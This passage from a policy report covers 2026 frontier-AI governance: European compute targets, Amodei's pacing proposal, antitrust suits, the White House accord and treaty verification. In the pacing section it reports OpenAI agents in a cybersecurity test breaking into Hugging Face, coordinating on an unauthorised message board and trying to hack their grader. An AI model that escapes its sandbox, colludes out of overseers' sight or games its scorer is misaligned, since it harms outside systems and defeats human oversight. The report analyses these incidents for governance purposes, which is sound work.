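The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, because American companies spend part of this money on data centres abroad, including in Europe. Von der Leyen's figure also covers more than AI. Even so, Europe would need years to spend what American companies spend in months. American firms also have better access to capital. They attracted 75 per cent of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, against 6 per cent for the EU and 5 per cent for Britain.

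At the end of November, Snabe presented a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, according to Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026). A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). Snabe's plan is not binding (The News International, *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race*, 2026), and its main aim is to get European industry to adopt AI faster.

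The target is very ambitious. In mid-2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing and China 15 per cent, which left 10 per cent for everyone else. Suppose Europe has 5 per cent now, and world capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have. To triple its share in four years, Europe would need annual growth of:

2.5 × ∜3 ≈ 3.3-fold

That adds up to about 117-fold growth by the end of 2030. The Commission expects the gigafactories to more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. On the same assumptions, world capacity would grow about sixfold in the two years before the gigafactories open. Private companies would have to build most of the rest, although electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. If officials count every data centre in Europe, Microsoft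 and Amazon could help Europe reach 15 per cent without making it more independent.

### Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates

Like Europe, Japan and India want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and neither needs a frontier model to do so. Japan subsidises domestic cloud computing, supports its own AI companies and hopes to build on its strength in chipmaking. Bego notes that Japan has also relaxed its rules to favour innovation. India set up a technology fund in 2025 and supports domestic makers of military AI, partly because it thought its equipment had performed poorly in clashes with Pakistan. Its successful public digital systems for payments and identity could also help AI spread.

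The United Arab Emirates has taken a more direct route to the frontier by hosting an American lab. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Such a project can speed up frontier development if it gives a leading lab land and electricity sooner than the lab could get them at home. But the lab still needs American chips and the US government's permission to export them, so the Emirates gain more influence and income than independence.

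### Effects on the frontier

A gigafactory would be big enough to train a frontier model by the standards of 2025. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a lab used 100,000 of them at 40 per cent of full speed, it could match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in less than three weeks:

100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

(6.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 19 days

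By late 2028, however, the frontier will have advanced. A European lab would also have to share the machines, because the EU wants them to serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially start-ups and smaller companies. The most obvious candidate to use them is France's Mistral, which has not kept pace with the leading American and Chinese labs. Its best-known recent support came from a company, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, citing European strategic autonomy.

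The plan will add only a little to demand for chips. By Chris McGuire's estimates, 600,000 H200s would equal about 2 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. The gigafactories will use more powerful chips, but Nvidia's output will also have grown by then. While chips remain scarce, the plan could slow an American lab slightly.

European adoption may speed up frontier development more, by giving American labs more customers. In a June 2026 report, the Commission expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers. If postponed rules and Snabe's programme lead a German manufacturer to buy AI a year sooner, some of the money may help pay for OpenAI's or Anthropic's next training run.

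Bego expects more buyers to pay a "sovereignty premium", choosing a weaker or more expensive product because its supplier is politically reliable. Orders for the European satellite company Eutelsat rose after the United States threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, a more advanced American service. Many AI buyers could make the same choice if an older model does the job. Späth argues on similar grounds that governments waste effort on a frontier contest they cannot win, effort they could spend choosing their foreign suppliers more carefully. Settling for a weaker model works less well for long, difficult tasks, where the best models have a much larger advantage.

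Bego also describes how state competition could keep frontier spending high. If investors lost faith in AI, governments might decide that their leading companies were too important to fail and cover some of the cost of data centres. Investors might instead turn to cheaper open models, which would help countries that are behind. She calls her conclusions speculative. Frontier companies' revenue has grown rapidly in 2026, so the industry may never need a rescue.

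She thinks defence is the other way smaller countries could catch up. Military contracts helped create Silicon Valley, and high defence spending could give European AI companies their first large customers. But American and European defence start-ups together raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the sector's investment goes into drones and other autonomous systems, which don't require a frontier model.

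## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. They supported pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than labs could so that safety work can keep up. Their proposal shows how much rivalry with China limits labs that say they want to slow down.

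### The events behind the proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two developments changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that shortly before Amodei published his essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning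 about AI.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for safety research. His plan has three steps, which governments and labs need not take strictly in order:

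1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives an outside team, such as METR's, the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the lab trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
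3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two depend on it, because a speed limit means little if no outsider can check whether labs follow it. Labs already publish long safety reports, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

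Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can reveal that a lab has broken a promise, but it can't fine the lab or stop a training run.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each country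 its deterrent. However, a speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellites could photograph missile launchers but can't show how fast a lab's research is going.

### Slowing down while keeping chips from China

Amodei wrote that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs, which would otherwise overtake them if they did not slow down too. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had made the same case for chip controls to Jordan Schneider in 2025.

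The current American lead is too short to provide the extra year or two he hoped to gain, since estimates up to April 2026 put Chinese models seven or eight months behind. By his own rule, American labs can't slow down that much unless their lead grows or China slows down too. The two solutions also conflict, because tighter chip controls give Beijing less reason to cooperate.

A moderate slowdown would use up the lead gradually. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and cut their speed to three-quarters of the Chinese labs' speed. They would lose a quarter of a month of lead every month, so Chinese labs would catch up after:

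8 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 32 months

The writer Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. One country might be ahead in cyberattack and another in factory robots, and a better model doesn't produce a fleet of drones without minerals, factories and engineers. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act against Taiwan and tempt it to do so. A longer lead could therefore give labs time for safety work but also make war more likely.

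### Support and suspicion in the industry

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but called the direction correct. OpenAI's Sam Altman also agreed and promised to admit embedded evaluators. He said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

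Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. His opposition matters because a voluntary agreement is harder to keep if a company outside it can win customers by moving faster.

The labs also had commercial and political reasons to support pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and did not delay the offering, whereas Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

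### Washington's response

President Trump called the proposal a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). The day after the essay came out, he said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and should not demand a government approval process. He argued that market pressure already disciplines the labs, as does product liability, which requires companies to pay for harm their products cause. His response was not an official refusal, because he had left his post as White House AI adviser in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

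Any lab can slow down without permission, as Sacks said, but a lab that does so alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. That is why the labs wanted to coordinate.

Serving officials were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law. He questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

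### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement. But if several labs agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers may get worse models for the same price.

Amodei had written that labs would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

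On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and damages of three times the customers' loss. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies' request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the customers who might lose out.

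The plaintiffs may struggle to show what the companies agreed to do. In their 12 September endorsements, the executives supported a slower pace but did not say how much slower or when the slowdown would start.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but Congress had not enacted one when the consumers sued. Congress loosened antitrust law for joint research in 1984 for the opposite purpose, to help American companies move faster against Japan.

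The labs may not need an antitrust waiver for every kind of cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods is probably easier to defend than agreeing on a limit to the pace of development. If Congress set a limit for every lab, the labs would not have to agree on one among themselves.

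### Reactions in Beijing and Europe

The clearest official reply came from China's foreign ministry. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a press conference on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan, citing the Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". The News International mentions the commerce ministry only as rejecting American accusations of distillation. Guo's statement is more reliable evidence of Beijing's position because a named official made it on a known occasion.

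The Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook and quoted three Chinese researchers who criticised it. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that pacing would need China's cooperation but wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Chinese officials agree, they will treat even a sincere proposal from an American lab as a move by the American state.

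The Chinese critics had identified a real weakness in the plan. Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown during which it would stay behind.

Hsiao reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not proposed a halt, so their response left open whether they would accept a slower pace. Europe has little frontier development of its own to slow down, so it could contribute more by applying the AI Act to American labs.

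### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the most detailed case that it can. Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs spend on it, while continuing to put AI to use. He argues that America's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

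Parrack puts the American advantage in total compute at about 9 to 1. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, because American compute is spread over more companies. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't simply divide a problem among more machines. His estimate fits the same square-root rule that Ajeya Cotra applied to labour:

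√3.5 ≈ 1.9

On this rule, an American lab could give up much of its research compute and still keep pace:

| American lab's research compute, compared with the Chinese lab's | Share of its full research compute | Research speed, compared with the Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | Equal |

The lab could spend the rest on safety and security. Parrack adds that the country could also use far more AI than China in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the compute left over for other uses would differ by:

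(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17 times

If three American labs each matched the Chinese amount, the ratio would still be 15.

Pacing development might not delay it overall. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has also warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A slower pace could avoid some of these setbacks and would give labs time to protect their models from spies.

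He considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** This would hurt because no single lab controls all American compute. A lab with a fifth of it would have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China, but a lab with a tenth would have slightly less than China. Antitrust law would also make it harder for American labs to pool theirs.
- **Export controls might fail while American labs are moving slowly.** The Trump administration has already relaxed them for the H200. If the American advantage in total compute fell by half, and each lab's advantage fell with it, research at full speed would be only about 1.3 times as fast as in China.
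- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Estimates of the lead in 2026 have ranged from weeks to nine months, so officials could easily misjudge it. A lab that had kept its spare compute could speed up again, but only if it noticed in time.

The weakest assumption is that faster research produces a growing lead. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, Chinese labs would need a year to make the progress that American labs make in about 6.3 months, and the American lead would grow by almost six months a year. But estimates of the lead have risen only from an average of seven months through the end of 2025 to possibly nine months in November 2026.

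Parrack's estimate applies to labs at equal capability, but a lab that is behind can save work by copying. If copying explains most of the difference, a slowdown would set the United States back less than the raw figures suggest, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. If rented chips explain it, a slowdown is viable for the United States only if it enforces the new limits on renting. Parrack recognises part of the problem when he calls the American lead illusory if China can steal or distil its way to the frontier.

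### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect labs from lawsuits. In reply to Sacks, Amodei argued that liability is necessary but not enough. He still wanted tighter export controls and supported three bills on them.

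Amodei again called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. A week later, he said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

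In December 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. A small effect is plausible because other labs are still training models and Anthropic's researchers are still improving methods they can use when training starts. The security work Anthropic completes during the delay could do more good than the added time.

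Commercial competition is a more likely reason for the short delay than competition with China. Even if all American labs had stopped for six weeks, they would have used up less than a fifth of an eight-month lead. Only Anthropic stopped pretraining, so OpenAI and Google could preserve the national lead while taking Anthropic's customers.

### What the public wants

Most Americans would prefer slower development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. It also cites a September Quinnipiac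 University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers do not show how many Americans would still support slowing down if it meant China took the lead. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead. A poll asking whether America should slow down "even if China does not" would probably find less support than one asking about a joint slowdown. Trump's charge that pacing helps China encourages voters to think about America slowing down alone, while Amodei's plan for global coordination encourages them to think about a joint slowdown.

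### Whether anyone slowed down

By early December 2026, the federal government had neither granted an antitrust waiver nor set a limit on the pace of development. It had encouraged outside evaluation in the White House accord, but Trump had opposed the slowdown, which made a binding limit less likely.

The labs changed their safety practices more than their speed. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and delayed training. OpenAI also paused training and cancelled a release in September, but its own safety problems would explain both decisions without any agreement to slow down. METR's October study still found Anthropic speeding up, but it came too early to measure the effect of the training delay, which the AI Futures Project estimated would be too small to notice.

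## The White House accord and the talks between the United States and China

President Trump rejected the labs' proposal to slow down, but his administration shared some of the fears behind it. Between May and November 2026, it arranged to test more models before release, signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and held talks on AI with China.

### Testing models before release

In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, the federal centre that had evaluated DeepSeek's models, can examine the companies' models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and the department later renegotiated them to fit Trump's action plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* calls the announcement a sharp change from prioritising rapid innovation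 to beat China. But CAISI had never stopped testing models, even when observers expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

Trump went further on 2 June, when he signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. He told officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that he signed it without a public ceremony, and describes it as a return to the kind of review he ended when he revoked Biden's order 17 months earlier.

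Biden's order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, whereas Trump's invited them to let the government review their models. Officials can learn more from a review than from reported results, but they learn nothing if the developer refuses.

The administration justified the June order mainly on security grounds. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order's aims include hardening computer systems against attack and protecting American technology from theft by adversaries. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly". Fear of a rival can therefore support testing as well as speed, because a model that finds weaknesses in software could help China attack American networks. That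 fear is a weaker reason to test for dangers that don't involve an adversary, such as a lab losing control of its own agents.

In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the review framework at a White House meeting. The administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. Labs that don't know the thresholds can't plan for a review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the decision not to publish.

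Labs also had reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was, because Anthropic had regained its foreign users that summer only after promising to work with officials on future releases.

A government review may delay a release by days or weeks, but it slows development much less. While officials test a finished model, the lab can use it for its own research and start training the next one.

### What the six companies signed

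On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with them. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump published the accord online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but it is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

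The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
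2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The passage on hacking responds to cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed, in which models reached outside systems during testing.

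The board committee addresses another weakness, which is that executives can ignore warnings from an internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee of directors can overrule executives, provided its members understand the problem and are willing to delay a profitable product.

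The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. The accord briefly states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories commit to them whether or not that happens. For now, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

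Amodei treated the accord as a step towards a law, calling it only "a start", but according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* he also said that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and he used the accord to argue that a law was unnecessary.

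### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, such as a cap on compute, a waiting period between models or a level of capability at which a lab must stop. The auditors check whether a company's controls work, so a lab could double its pace of development and still pass every audit. Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks before he signed, and the accord did not require him to change that position.

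The accord's outside evaluators are also weaker than the embedded ones Amodei had proposed. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An evaluator who depends on a lab for the next contract may hesitate to criticise it, and outsiders would struggle to detect this without seeing the findings.

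The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin calls its safeguards sensible but notes that it relies on the words "believe" and "should". He expects it to slow nobody down until companies lose more from safety failures than they gain by racing ahead. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise, but a statement about what companies should do is harder to enforce than one about what they will do.

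The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that voluntary measures need binding enforcement or federal oversight to back them. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. Londono considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

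The advantage of self-regulation here is speed. The six companies agreed to outside audits in September 2026, while Illinois, the first state to require them, won't begin doing so until 2028. If auditors find that a lab's controls are failing, a board committee could hold back a model long before any law required it to.

By early December there was no clear example of this. Two months after the signing, Anthropic delayed its next training run, but it had called for a slower pace before the accord existed, and the accord did not require a delay. Commercial pressure remained strong. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time of the signing, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

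### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Carter reported that its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. The choice suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a security matter. The members also include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. His department helped direct the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and he spoke for the administration after that month's talks with China.

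A group with these members could coordinate model testing, export controls and diplomacy, which different agencies now handle. It could also make testing more secret, since intelligence officials rarely publish what they find. Both possibilities are speculative because Trump announced the force without defining its powers. No lab is known to have changed its plans in response.

### What the two governments said they agreed

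American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but they issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the agreement in its written summary of the meeting.

Safety became more prominent in 2026. Before Trump met Xi in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

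After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's computers, for example, a quick explanation through the channel could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack.

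A channel for reporting incidents doesn't restrict what either side builds, and both governments would have reasons to use it sparingly. For example, reporting that a model had broken into a well-defended network would reveal to a rival how capable the model was.

On 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work despite the progress at the summit. His refusal is compatible with that progress, since a government can warn a rival about accidents without doing research with it. But it rules out much of what Conner, Murphy and Fritz had proposed.

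Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. What officials claimed afterwards went further than what the governments wrote down:

| Point | Who stated it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Trump | He gave no details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | The Chinese government | The phrase appears in China's account of the talks |
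| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | No written statement released after the talks includes it |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported the remarks by Trump and the Chinese government. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported Bessent's claim and that there was no written confirmation.

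Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, because leaders often agree privately on things their officials have not yet written down. But without a text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The Chinese phrase is broader than Bessent's claim but vaguer, because a commander who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is still technically in control.

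"Guardrails" is just as open to interpretation. Earlier that month Trump had said he didn't mind them as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A joint guardrail consistent with both remarks might ban a few dangerous uses of AI, but it could hardly limit the pace of development.

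Other governments also did not address the question of speed. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they set out in November their ambition to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". They accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### What a limit on speed would need

An agreement to develop AI more slowly would have to define speed in a way that inspectors could measure. Each plausible measure has a weakness:

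| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would measure | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a training run | Calculations used, in FLOP | Use better methods or distillation |
| Compute for research | Chips assigned to research | Pass off research as work for customers |
| The rate of progress | Scores on agreed tests | Hide its best model |
| The use of new models in research | Internal records of when staff start using each model | Use an unreported version |

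The rate of progress is hard to measure directly. In METR's study of Anthropic, reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a treaty had allowed up to 1.5 times the old rate, either side could have found an analysis to support its position.

Training compute is easier to measure because it depends on chips, which inspectors can count. Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for GPT-5. An H200 running at 40 per cent of full speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 90 days last about 7.8 million seconds. To reach the limit in that time, a cheater would need:

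10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, that many chips would use roughly 40 to 50 megawatts. A new data centre of that size would be visible in satellite images, but it would be hard to tell from them what it was doing. Its electricity use might not stand out either, since a large aluminium smelter uses ten times as much. The chips could also come from the black market. Smugglers allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, which would have held 50,000 chips at $50,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server.

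Better training methods would weaken the limit every year. If training costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a lab could match the banned model with about 8,000 chips after one year and 2,000 after two. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train V3. The two countries would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

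### Verification that both sides accept

Inspectors need to be able to catch cheating without being able to steal a lab's methods. They could check only the equipment. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, but answering customers' questions does not. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the connections between a data centre's chips are too slow for a large training run without seeing the software.

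Newer training methods make that check less reliable, because the practice runs used to train agents look a lot like serving customers. Inspectors might then need records of what the chips were doing, which are the records that labs most want to protect, as Anthropic's redactions in the METR study suggest.

Automatic monitoring, in which chips report their own location or workload, would raise a different problem of trust because the United States designs most of the chips China uses. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way in for outsiders. Nvidia denied it. Neither country would be likely to accept a monitoring device from the other that its own engineers had not helped to design and test.

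### What happens when someone cheats

Cheating matters less if the other side can catch it before it changes who is ahead. The time a cheater gains depends on how long the cheating lasts and how much faster the cheater moves than the agreement allows:

months gained = months undetected × (cheater's speed − agreed speed)

Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half of today's speed, and China secretly returns to full speed for six months. China gains 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 months of progress on the United States. If American labs start eight months ahead, they are still five months ahead when they discover the violation, and can speed up again.

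The result changes if AI is automating its own improvement. If the Chinese labs reached twice today's full speed, they would gain 6 × (2 − 0.5) = 9 months and take the lead. An agreement is therefore safer if it is made before research speeds up further, or if inspectors can detect cheating within weeks.

If American labs cheated by working at today's full speed for six months, their lead over China would grow from eight months to eleven. China would need some assurance against this, such as access to American data centres or the right to buy more chips. So far, Washington has instead tightened the limits on renting computing power.

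The agreement would also need a quick and credible response to a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, after five years of argument. That is longer than the period Amodei considers critical for AI, from 2026 to 2030.

### Whether an agreement is worth trying

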